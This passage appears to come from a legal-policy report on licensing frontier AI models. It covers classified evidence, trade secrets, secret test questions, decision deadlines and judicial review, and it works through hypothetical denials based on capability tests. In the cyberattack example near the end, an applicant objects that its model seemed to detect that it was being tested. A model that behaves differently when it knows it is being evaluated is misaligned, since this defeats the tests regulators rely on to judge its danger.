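William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, managed a company that developed military goods. The Defense Department revoked his security clearance over alleged Communist associations, his employer dismissed him, and he could not find other work in his field. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), he objected that the department had withheld much of the information against him and had not let him question any witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him because neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorized this procedure. It did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed the procedure if Congress had approved it. An AI agency that wants to rely on evidence the applicant cannot see should therefore have a statute that expressly allows it.

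Two Saudi pilots received even less information than Greene. Rogers (2004) recounts in *Tarek H. Jifry and Maan H. Zarie v. Federal Aviation Administration* that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) notified each man that he posed a security threat. When they asked for the supporting material, the TSA sent only the releasable material, which omitted the factual basis. The pilots could only deny the accusation, and they lost their US flying certificates.

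The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocations. Its judges read the classified reports privately and found the basis for the TSA's conclusion "obvious". They held that notice, a chance to reply in writing and this private review were enough. But they doubted that the pilots, as foreigners living abroad, had any due process rights, and they gave the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft outside the United States little weight against preventing another terrorist attack. A US developer seeking to sell its main product at home would have a stronger claim on both points.

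The D.C. Circuit required more in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought four Oregon wind farm companies with sites near restricted airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, objected, and President Obama blocked the deal. Ralls had submitted written arguments, met officials and answered their questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence. The court held that the government must notify a company in this position, give it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but may withhold the classified evidence.

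The statute in *Ralls* barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a purchase. The court held that it could still review the procedure he had followed, because Congress had not clearly excluded constitutional claims. A developer could cite that holding to challenge an unfair procedure under the July FRONTIER Act before a final order.

A trial judge then let Ralls see the unclassified material and rebut it in writing, after which CFIUS would update its recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation* reports that the committee handed over 3,487 pages in November 2014. A version of that article on Mondaq notes that the litigation had not changed the committee's decision. An applicant that wins the right to see the evidence may therefore still be denied a license.

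China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, saw much more of the case against it. The FCC revoked its authority to operate US communication lines in 2021, after the company filed 134 pages of argument in two rounds. The government withheld evidence gathered through secret surveillance, and the FCC refused to hold a live hearing. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Edwards, 2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on the unclassified record alone. The judges then read the classified file to see whether anything in it would have helped the company, and found nothing.

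The company had not disputed the most important facts, such as who owned it and whether it could misroute US traffic, so more procedure would probably have added little. The FCC had also made the court's job easier by calling the classified evidence "not necessary" to its findings.

In a companion case, China Telecom challenged a trial judge's refusal to disclose the surveillance evidence. In *United States of America v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (Henderson, 2022), the appeals court dismissed the dispute as moot and vacated the refusal, so it never decided whether the FCC could have based its decision on that evidence.

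The courts also avoided the issue when TikTok challenged the law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the US market. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok could not see. Lawfare reports that TikTok proposed that the court appoint a special master to reduce the unfairness. The D.C. Circuit accepted the classified evidence but did not rely on it, and rejected TikTok's proposal as moot. A footnote in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) likewise limits the holding to the public record. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and suggested that Congress or the judiciary's rules committee consider a way to handle it.

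### The minimum and where it weakens

*Ralls* gives the best working minimum for an applicant that has a property interest at stake. Before the decision takes effect, the agency must:

1. notify the applicant of what it proposes to do;
2. give it the unclassified evidence on which the agency relies; and
3. let it answer that evidence.

The property requirement is an obstacle for a first-time applicant. Ralls already owned the wind farm companies under Oregon law, and the court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had no protected interest because it bought them knowing the President might object. A developer could argue that it likewise owned its model before it applied. But Ralls had completed a lawful purchase, while a licensing statute would forbid release from the start, so refusing a license would not take away any permission the developer already had. A court could reasonably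 accept either argument.

The minimum also shrinks as the classified share of the evidence grows. If all the important evidence is classified, the applicant gets roughly what the Saudi pilots got, a denial supported only by a bare conclusion. The government decides what to classify, so an agency could make a weak test harder to challenge by classifying it. A judge who reads the file can check whether the secrecy is justified, but judges rarely overrule the government on this.

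The timing of notice is another weak point. In cases about terrorist organizations, the D.C. Circuit has held that the government may give notice after acting if it shows a court that earlier notice would harm security. An AI agency could probably justify delayed notice for a model already in use, but not for one that cannot be released until the agency decides.

The Ninth Circuit has gone further than *Ralls* in one respect. The government had frozen an Oregon charity's assets partly on classified evidence, and the court held in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012) that due process required the government to consider measures such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost that part of the case because the court thought those measures would not have changed the result.

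An agency can avoid most of these disputes by writing a denial that unclassified evidence alone can support, as the FCC did. It should do so whenever it can, because courts have repeatedly preferred to decide cases on unclassified evidence.

### The applicant's own secrets

An application might explain how the developer trained its model and how it protects the weights. Disclosing this information could help competitors copy the training methods or help thieves steal the weights.

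The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such information without legal authority. An employee who does so faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from the job. A company cannot sue under the act, but *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) lets it sue under the APA to stop an agency from releasing its data. The act mostly does not cover the staff of private verifiers, so a licensing statute should bind them separately. The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House would require rules for protecting trade secrets in verifiers' reports.

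Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. Many courts used to apply the exemption only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

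A developer's training methods would normally qualify as confidential under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the agency must always have assured the applicant that it would keep the information private, so an applicant should get that assurance in writing. Test results that the agency produced itself are harder to protect because the agency did not obtain them from the applicant, but it could still withhold details that would reveal the applicant's secrets.

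The government may owe a company compensation if it breaks a promise to keep the company's data confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires compensation when the government takes property. From 1972 to 1978, the statute promised to keep such data confidential, so using or disclosing data covered by that promise could be a taking. In 1978, Congress specified what data the EPA could use and disclose. Companies that submitted data after that accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell, so the government owed them no compensation.

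Congress could therefore probably make developers publish safety results without compensation, as long as it told them about the requirement before they applied. A developer might object, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for a share of the crop. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. If Congress requires licenses because of catastrophic risk, frontier models seem closer to the pesticides in *Monsanto* than to the raisins in *Horne*.

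The NRC's licensing hearings show how opponents can use confidential material without making it public. A nuclear company that wants to keep part of its application confidential must file a sworn statement explaining why. If an opponent needs the material, the hearing officer can issue a protective order that lets the opponent's lawyers and experts read it after they promise not to disclose it or use it elsewhere. The NRC can still publish the material if the public's need to understand the licensing decision outweighs the harm to the company.

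Frontier AI would make these orders harder to enforce, because an expert who studies one developer's methods this year might work for another next year. The order could bar experts from competing work for a time, although some of the best would then decline to take part. Heavy redaction of decisions also hurts later applicants, because it hides what the agency requires. The agency should at least publish how it interpreted the criterion, even if it removes everything specific to the model.

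### Keeping test questions secret

An applicant that fails a secret test will want to see the questions, and the agency will worry that future models will be trained on them. The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). A union wanted to examine an aptitude test that its members had failed when they applied for better jobs. The company would show the test to a psychologist chosen by the union, but not to the union itself. The Court held that the federal labor board should not have ordered the company to give the test directly to the union, because its order did too little to prevent leaks.

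*Detroit Edison* was about labor law, not due process, but its compromise suits AI licensing well. An independent expert could check the questions and grading on the applicant's behalf. The agency could also disclose the capability it measured, the testing conditions, the grading method and some retired questions. The applicant would need only the testing conditions to contest its two cyberattack scores, since nobody disputes the questions.

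FOIA may threaten the test's secrecy more than the applicant does. Exemption 4 would not normally cover questions that the agency's staff wrote, and in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court narrowed Exemption 2, which agencies had used to withhold sensitive internal material. The agency could classify questions that would help someone build a weapon, but it should not classify ordinary questions just to keep developers from seeing them. Congress could protect active test questions by expressly exempting them from FOIA.

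### A denial based on a classified biology test

Suppose the agency refuses the applicant a license because of a classified biological-weapons test. The test has 50 questions, and the agency refuses any model that gives dangerous help on more than 20% of them. The applicant's model gave such help on 12, or 24%. The agency tells the applicant only that the model failed. The agency cannot easily justify the refusal with the unclassified evidence instead, because the experts disagree about the extracted laboratory procedure.

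The table compares four ways to let the applicant challenge the result.

| Possible mistake | Unclassified summary | Cleared counsel and expert | Private review by a judge | Retest by a neutral laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency tested an old version of the model | Applicant can show it if the summary names the version | They can show it | Judge would probably miss it | Corrects it |
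| Graders counted harmless answers as dangerous | Applicant cannot tell | They can show it | Judge would probably miss it | Corrects it if new graders do the work |
| The same help is in textbooks | Applicant can argue only in general terms | They can show it | Judge would probably miss it | Helps only if the laboratory checks |
| The 20% limit is unreasonable | Applicant can argue it if the summary gives the limit | They can argue it | Judge can ask for reasons | Does not help |
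| The file does not support the denial | Applicant cannot tell | They can show it | Judge can see it | Does not help |

An unclassified summary is the least burdensome option and should come first. It could include the model version, the safeguards in use, the limit and the score without revealing dangerous test questions. The applicant might quickly discover from it that the agency had tested the wrong model.

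Cleared counsel can challenge the most evidence, but only with help from a cleared biologist, since few lawyers can judge whether a model's answer would work in a laboratory. Cleared counsel also could not discuss the classified answers with the applicant's engineers unless the engineers had clearances too. The government controls clearances, so it could delay the case by taking months to approve the applicant's team.

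Private review by a judge gives the applicant the least chance to rebut evidence, although Congress has used it before. Under section 46111 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, an administrative law judge reviews classified information in some aviation security cases without the other side present. This might work for a short intelligence report about a pilot. In a technical dispute over biology, a judge who hears only from the agency could easily accept a mistake that an expert would notice. Having the judge appoint a neutral expert would help considerably.

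A neutral retest has the advantage that the applicant can benefit without learning a single question. But a different score would not prove that the first one was wrong. If the 50 questions are a random sample of the questions the agency could have asked, the standard error of the first score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.06,$$

or six percentage points. Suppose the laboratory asks 50 new questions and the model gives dangerous help on 8, or 16%. The applicant would say it had passed, and the agency could say that the model had passed one test and failed another. The combined result is 20 out of 100, exactly at the limit. The agency should therefore decide before the retest whether to combine the scores or use only the new one.

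The best arrangement is probably to give every applicant a summary of the evidence, retest if the applicant identifies a plausible mistake, and involve cleared counsel and an expert when the dispute is about grading. A court could still read the classified file, but it would also have the applicant's criticisms and the results of any retest. Few laboratories have both the clearances to do a retest and enough independence from the agency and the AI industry, so the agency would have to arrange access to one before the first application arrives.

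## Decision deadlines, deemed approval and delay

In the earlier examples, the agency gave the applicant an answer. Suppose instead that an applicant files its test results and answers two rounds of questions, but fourteen months after filing, staff say only that the application is under review. The applicant has no denial to challenge and cannot legally release the model.

### Suing over silence

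Section 555(b) of the APA requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time". Section 558(c) repeats the duty for license applications and adds that the agency "shall make its decision". Courts enforce these duties under section 706(1), which requires them to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited what courts can do about agency inaction. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage possible wilderness areas in Utah. The Court unanimously held that section 706(1) lets courts compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The groups lost because the statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for preservation but let it decide how.

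A claim that the agency has failed to act on a license application easily meets this test, since a license is one of the discrete actions the APA lists and section 558(c) requires a decision. A general complaint that the agency runs its licensing program too slowly would fail. A court also cannot tell the agency what to decide if the statute leaves that to the agency's judgment, so an applicant might win its lawsuit and still be denied a license.

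The D.C. Circuit's test for unreasonable delay comes from a case about telephone bills. Consumer groups wanted the FCC to decide whether AT&T had to repay overcharges, and the FCC had let one of the two inquiries sit for almost five years. Judge Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, usually called *TRAC*, drew six factors from earlier decisions:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
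2. A timetable in the statute may give that rule its content.
3. Courts tolerate less delay when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court considers how speeding up one matter would affect the agency's other priorities.
5. It also considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It does not have to find any impropriety behind the delay.

The consumer groups asked the court to order the FCC to decide. Because the FCC had promised to act by certain dates, the court instead kept the case open and required the agency to report its progress every 60 days.

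### The applicant's chances after 14 months

If the licensing statute has no deadline, the applicant would probably lose. Edwards quoted an earlier ruling that a reasonable time for setting rates means "months, occasionally a year or two", and 14 months is within that range. The applicant's best argument is the fifth factor, because a frontier model loses value much faster than a telephone company's claim to a rate increase. The third factor could help either side, since the model might speed up medical research and the agency would say that its caution protects lives. On the fourth factor, speeding up this application would delay few others, but the agency might have to take evaluators off a more dangerous model. A sympathetic judge might order progress reports.

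If the statute set a 180-day deadline, the agency would be about eight months late and plainly in breach. Courts disagree about whether a missed deadline is enough for them to order an agency to act. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day deadline for generic drug applications. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the FDA had broken the law but refused to order faster decisions, because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue. The Tenth Circuit, by contrast, held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) that when an agency misses a deadline set by Congress, a court must compel it to act.

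The applicant would therefore win in the Tenth Circuit and have a decent chance in Washington, D.C., where it could point out that the queue is very short. But it may not be able to choose where to sue. Under *TRAC*, if a statute sends challenges to final decisions to a particular court of appeals, suits over delay must go there too.

An applicant should also complain to the agency before suing. The telephone company Qwest argued that the FCC had missed a statutory deadline and that its petition was therefore granted automatically. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because Qwest had not first raised it with the FCC, as the communications statute required. Appeals within an agency can also stall. The e-cigarette company NJOY sued to make the FDA decide its internal appeal, according to Tobacco Law Blog.

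### What happens on the day after the deadline

A deadline's practical effect depends on what the statute says will happen if the agency misses it.

| Design | Example | Time limit | If the agency has not acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic result | New tobacco products | 180 days | The product still needs authorization; the company can sue |
| Waiting period | Large mergers | Usually 30 days | The companies may merge, but the government may still sue |
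| Deemed approval | Telephone companies' requests for relief from regulation | One year, plus up to 90 days | The company has everything it asked for |
| Affirmative finding | New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days, plus up to 90 more | The company may not start production; the EPA must normally refund its fee |

The tobacco deadline has not worked. The tobacco company Altria (2026) alleges in a September 2026 complaint that the FDA has never complied with it. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FDA took an average of 507 days to review tobacco applications from 2018 to 2025. GAO's *Tobacco Products* attributes much of the backlog to a surge of more than 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, up from just over 1,000 in the previous two years. Almost 132,000 applications were still waiting at the end of 2025. USA Vape Lab sued the FDA after waiting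 more than five years for a decision (Tobacco Reporter's *USA Vape Lab Sues FDA Over PMTA Delay*).

An AI agency could follow the FDA in letting a late review turn into informal permission, even though it would never receive millions of applications. The FDA's May 2026 guidance gives low enforcement priority to certain tobacco products whose applications are still pending (FDA Law Blog, *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*). A developer in that position could sell its model but would depend on the agency's continued goodwill. The FDA (2026) has since announced that it may replace its application rules altogether.

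Merger review moves faster because a merger can go ahead if the government does not act before the waiting period ends. The antitrust agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which they do for only a few percent of reported mergers. To block a merger after that, they normally have to go to court. An AI statute could likewise let a developer release its model if the agency has not acted within 60 days, while the agency kept its power to stop the model later. This would suit a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but published model weights cannot be recalled.

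Deemed approval puts the most pressure on an agency. A telephone company can ask the FCC to stop applying a regulation to it, and the request is granted automatically if the FCC does not act in time (D.C. Circuit, 2006). The FCC has sometimes denied a request just before the deadline. CEI, which favors deregulation, complains in *FCC Delays as Long as Possible, Keeps Price Controls* that the FCC took the full year and 90 days to deny a Qwest petition. An AI agency facing automatic approval would have the same reason to deny any application it had not finished reading.

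Chemical regulation changed in the opposite direction. Under the original 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA intervened. Since 2016, it has had to wait for the EPA to make a finding about the chemical's risks. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. That is a poor record, but companies that wait do not expose anyone to unreviewed chemicals.

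Nuclear licensing also requires a finding, and the government has recently tried to speed it up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gives the NRC 25 months after accepting an application to decide on new reactors that use an already licensed design at or next to an existing nuclear site. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further by directing the NRC to adopt rules with a limit of 18 months for any new reactor and one year for keeping an existing reactor running. The clock may stop only for the applicant's failures, and a cap on the hourly fees the NRC may charge is meant to enforce the limits.

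Neither measure automatically grants a license when the NRC misses a deadline. An applicant normally could not sue to enforce a deadline set only by executive order. It could sue once the NRC had put the deadline in a binding rule, because under *Norton* courts can enforce duties imposed by regulations with the force of law.

### Approval that no court can examine

An agency's failure to act can also protect a bad approval. In 2006, with one seat empty, the FCC split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted part of a Verizon petition about its broadband services and denied the rest. The deadline passed and the whole petition was deemed granted, although even the two commissioners who supported the draft had wanted to deny part of it.

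Verizon's competitors sued and lost. Randolph (2007), in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that a tied vote is not an act of the commission. Congress had granted the petition through the statute, so the court had no agency decision or reasoning to review. He acknowledged that this removed review in what might be "the hardest cases". Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Ed Markey, responded by calling for an end to approval by inaction, according to the Benton Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*.

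If an AI statute copied the telephone law's deemed-approval rule, a tied vote in the licensing commission could leave a developer with an unconditional license, even if half the members wanted to refuse the model and the other half wanted to license it with strict security conditions.

A 2014 electricity auction in New England raised the region's annual cost of reserving power capacity from about $1.2 billion to $3 billion. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) split 2–2 on whether to approve the result or hold a hearing, and the prices took effect automatically. Judge Brown (2016), in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, thought one side's legal position was "questionable at best" but held that the court had no power to examine it and that any remedy had to come from Congress.

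Brown contrasted this with two statutes that do allow review. Under the first, a tribal gambling agreement counts as approved after 45 days without a decision, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the statute, so a court can check whether it does. The second lets people sue over the Federal Election Commission's failure to act on a complaint. When the commission deadlocks, courts take its reasons from the statements of the members who voted to dismiss.

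In 2018 Congress gave opponents of a new electricity price the right to appeal when FERC deadlocks. Under section 824d of title 16 of the U.S. Code, a 2–2 tie now counts as an order accepting the price, and each commissioner must explain his or her position in writing. *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly* describes the purpose as preserving appeal rights that a deadlock would otherwise have eliminated. The Third Circuit was the first court to use the provision to review what it called "action by inaction". It considered the challenges on the merits and rejected them, RTO Insider's *America’s Water Infrastructure Act of 2018* reports.

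The FERC provision would need broader wording for AI, because it covers only tie votes and the lack of a quorum. In the main AI bills, many of the decisions would be made by a single official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, who could miss a deadline for other reasons.

### What a year of delay costs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a 12-month review it would grow by a factor of

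$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 2^{3.3} \approx 10.$$

| Length of review | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 14 months, as for the applicant | 3.9 | 15 times |
| 18 months, the limit for new reactors | 5.0 | 32 times |

METR estimates that the best public models can handle tasks that take people up to 27 hours. If review took a year and the trend continued, an applicant that filed such a model today would release it when the newest models could handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

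The model would not necessarily lose nine-tenths of its value, because domestic rivals would wait for licenses too. The applicant would mostly fall behind foreign developers and models that companies use only internally. The delay may also make release safer by giving defenders another year to prepare. But the test results in the file would be a year old, and researchers might by then have found ways to get much more out of the same model.

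Whether automatic approval is worth its risk depends on a comparison. Let $d$ be the cost to society of each month of delay and $m$ the number of months that automatic approval saves. Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe that a finished review would have prevented, and $C$ its cost. Automatic approval is better only if

$$dm > pC.$$

Suppose each month of delay costs $300 million, the agency is eight months late and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Automatic approval is then better only if $p$ is below 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. The agency could seldom tell whether a model's risk is above or below that threshold. The applications still open at the deadline are also likely to be the most doubtful, as Randolph's remark about hard cases suggests, so the average risk of a frontier model would understate $p$.

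Automatic approval therefore seems a bad choice for new frontier models, though it could work for minor updates to a licensed one. There is also a strong case against simply waiting for the agency to act. Officials are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a useful product that arrived late, and the tobacco figures show that a deadline achieves little when the agency faces no penalty for missing it. If a model must stay off the market until the agency makes a finding, the agency needs some other reason to hurry, such as losing its fee or having to explain each late case to Congress. A statute could also require courts to order a decision within a set number of days once the deadline has passed, which would avoid the result in *Barr*.

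### Extensions, stopped clocks and provisional licenses

An agency will sometimes have a good reason to need more time, such as a retest that contradicts the first result. The telephone and chemical laws both allow an extension but cap its length. An AI statute could allow one extension of, say, 60 days and require the agency to state in writing which question it still has to answer.

An agency's power to stop the clock on a deadline is harder to control. In the New England case, the grid operator filed its auction results on 28 February, and FERC asked for more information on 27 June. The operator replied on 17 July, and the prices took effect about 60 days later. The statute's notice period is 60 days, but the whole process took more than six months. If an AI agency could restart the clock with every new question, it could postpone a decision indefinitely, and the applicant could hardly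 refuse to answer. It would be fairer to pause the clock only while the applicant prepares its reply. The law could also require the agency to declare the application complete, or list what is missing, within the first two weeks.

A provisional license would reduce the harm from delay without deciding whether to grant a full license. After six months, for instance, the applicant could offer its model to a limited number of vetted customers from its own servers, with the safeguards the evaluators had already tested. The agency would learn from real use, and the applicant would earn some revenue. A provisional license should not be automatic for a model whose danger is that someone might steal it, or for one that has already failed a serious test.

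A provisional license is a license under the APA, so its holder could claim section 558(c)'s protections for existing licenses unless the statute says otherwise. The holder might even argue that the provisional license continues until the agency decides on a full one. Congress should therefore give provisional licenses a fixed end date and state that they create no right to a full license. The agency will still find it harder to refuse the full license once hospitals or banks have started to use the model.

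## How a court reviews a denial

An applicant challenging a final denial first has to file in the right court, which the licensing statute usually specifies.

### Which court

If the licensing statute has no provision on judicial review, the applicant sues in a federal district court under the APA. It normally has six years to sue and can choose among several districts, including the one where it has its headquarters. The loser can then appeal. Many licensing statutes instead send challenges directly to a court of appeals. A company that the FCC refuses a radio license can appeal only to the D.C. Circuit, within 30 days, and challenges to NRC licensing orders must be filed in a court of appeals within 60 days.

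The Supreme Court explained the advantage of direct review by a court of appeals in *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), a case about a citizen's request to suspend a reactor license. The district court and the court of appeals would read the same administrative record, so the district court's ability to hear witnesses would add little, and two rounds of review would take longer than one.

A district court is better than a court of appeals at sorting out an incomplete record, and it can act quickly on an urgent request. The July FRONTIER Act therefore makes sense in sending challenges to final emergency orders to district court first when the Secretary may have acted within days on little evidence. There is less reason to start there with a license denial that follows months of evaluation.

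Congress should choose one court to review denials, mainly so that applicants do not spend months arguing about where to sue. A single court would also give the few frontier developers one set of precedents. In August 2026, by contrast, the Fifth and Ninth Circuits reached opposite results on FDA e-cigarette orders within nine days of each other. The drawback is that only the Supreme Court could correct the chosen court's mistakes.

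### What the judges read

Under *Camp v. Pitts*, the court reviews the denial on the record the agency had when it decided. For a capability test, the record should include the logs of every attempt, the tools the testers used and the graders' notes. The applicant should submit its own experts' analysis before the decision, because a court will rarely accept it afterwards.

A court may look beyond the agency's original record if the agency left out material it had considered, or if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered evidence outside the original record and concluded that the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. An applicant would need similar evidence to show, for example, that the agency refused to license its model in order to help a rival.

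### Reasoned decisions

Once the court has settled that the agency had legal authority, a step that Bolinder (2026) argues judges must not skip, it applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, the APA's test of whether the decision was reasoned and supported by the record. (After a formal hearing, the APA's test for factual findings is "substantial evidence", which in practice is much the same.)

The leading case is about seat belts. In 1977, the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic belts, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, most of which drivers could permanently detach. The department repealed the requirement, reasoning that it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use.

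In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) held that the repeal was arbitrary. He wrote that an agency normally fails the test if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

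The department had made the second mistake. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, but the department had not written one sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point.

The justices split 5–4 on the belts. Surveys showed that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with ordinary ones. The department had discounted the surveys because the cars in them would not start until the belt was fastened, and because their owners were not typical drivers. White accepted that judgment as a matter for experts. But the department had not considered that an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so people who buckled up only sometimes might be protected all the time. The department could not just cite "substantial uncertainty". It had to explain the evidence it had and, generally, why it was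 acting without looking for more. The four dissenters thought its explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

Agencies can still act on poor data. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's decision to relax limits on media ownership. The FCC had concluded that the change was unlikely to reduce the number of stations owned by women and minorities. Its data had gaps, and opponents cited two studies that they said showed past relaxations had reduced that number. But the FCC had admitted the gaps, repeatedly asked for better data and interpreted the two studies differently from its opponents. The APA imposes no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies.

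The two cases are compatible, but they leave an AI agency to judge how much testing is enough. It does not have to run every test an applicant can think of, but it should explain why it did not wait if one more week of testing would probably have settled the matter.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess technical predictions. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The NRC knew this was uncertain because water might get into the salt beds where it expected to store the waste. The D.C. Circuit held that the NRC should have let that uncertainty affect individual licenses.

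The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. Justice O'Connor (1983) wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". Lawyers often quote this line without her other reasons, which were that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties, modeled what a leak would do, and used the assumption only for a limited purpose. The NRC had also offset it with a pessimistic assumption that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed.

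An AI licensing agency could meet most of those conditions, but not the one requiring a limited purpose. If the agency denies a license because of a capability test, its prediction decides the whole case.

The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railroad line in Utah. The federal railroad board's environmental study, more than 3,600 pages long, mentioned the extra oil drilling and refining the line might cause but did not fully analyze them. The D.C. Circuit found this insufficient. Justice Kavanaugh told courts not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about what to analyze if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared*, 2025).

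This fits with *Loper Bright*, which ended deference on questions of law but not on fact or policy. *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Bendisz, 2026) describes the two cases as pillars of the same approach. It also reports legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's objection that the Court tried this division in 1932 and could not maintain it. The AI applicant's dispute over "realistic conditions" would test the division again, because the court would define the phrase and the agency would decide whether certain software tools fit it.

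An AI agency would not necessarily get as much deference as the railroad board did. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the majority relied on the environmental statute being purely procedural, which means it requires a study but does not dictate the result. Ordinary review presumably still applies when an agency may have breached a substantive duty. A licensing criterion is substantive, so *Baltimore Gas* is probably the better guide.

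### An objection that nobody answered

An agency can lose in court because it failed to explain its decision, even if it is right about the science. In 2022, the EPA proposed a single plan to cut ozone pollution from 23 states. It chose the pollution controls by finding the point where more spending across those states would bring little extra benefit. Commenters warned that some states might drop out and that the EPA would then have to redo the analysis. The EPA issued the plan anyway and said the plan would still apply to whichever states remained. Courts then removed 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

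In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five Supreme Court justices suspended the plan for the challengers while their lawsuit continued. The EPA clearly knew about the problem, but Justice Gorsuch wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The Court would not consider a fuller explanation that the EPA published after oral argument. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states, so the missing answer might not have mattered. Vladeck's *92. How Ohio v. EPA Reshapes Equitable Relief* calls the majority's view of the courts' role "remarkably aggressive".

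Largely the same justices decided *Ohio* and *Seven County* within a year of each other, and it is hard to predict whether the Court would review an AI agency strictly, as in *Ohio*, or deferentially, as in *Seven County*. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, criticizes the Court for forgiving procedural mistakes by agencies that approve projects while punishing them in agencies that protect the environment. An AI agency that blocks products looks more like the second kind.

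Applicants should therefore put every serious objection in writing before the agency decides. *Ohio* involved a rule, so the EPA had to respond to public comments. The APA does not require such responses in an informal licensing case, but an agency that ignores an applicant's main objection has probably failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

### A disputed cyberattack test

Suppose again that a model qualifies for a license only if it succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts at a named cyberattack "under realistic conditions". The applicant's model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts (4%) in the plain setup and 8 of 50 (16%) with added tools. The agency denies the license based on the second result. The applicant objects that the sample is too small, that the testers' tools were unrealistic, and that the model seems to have detected that it was being tested.

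The first objection sounds strong. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate with tools runs from about 8% to 29%, so it includes rates that would pass. (Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova warned in a 2025 paper that the simplest way of calculating such intervals understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. This interval uses a better method for small samples.) But the agency does not have to be 95% sure. If it starts with no view about the success rate $r$, then after 8 successes in 50 attempts

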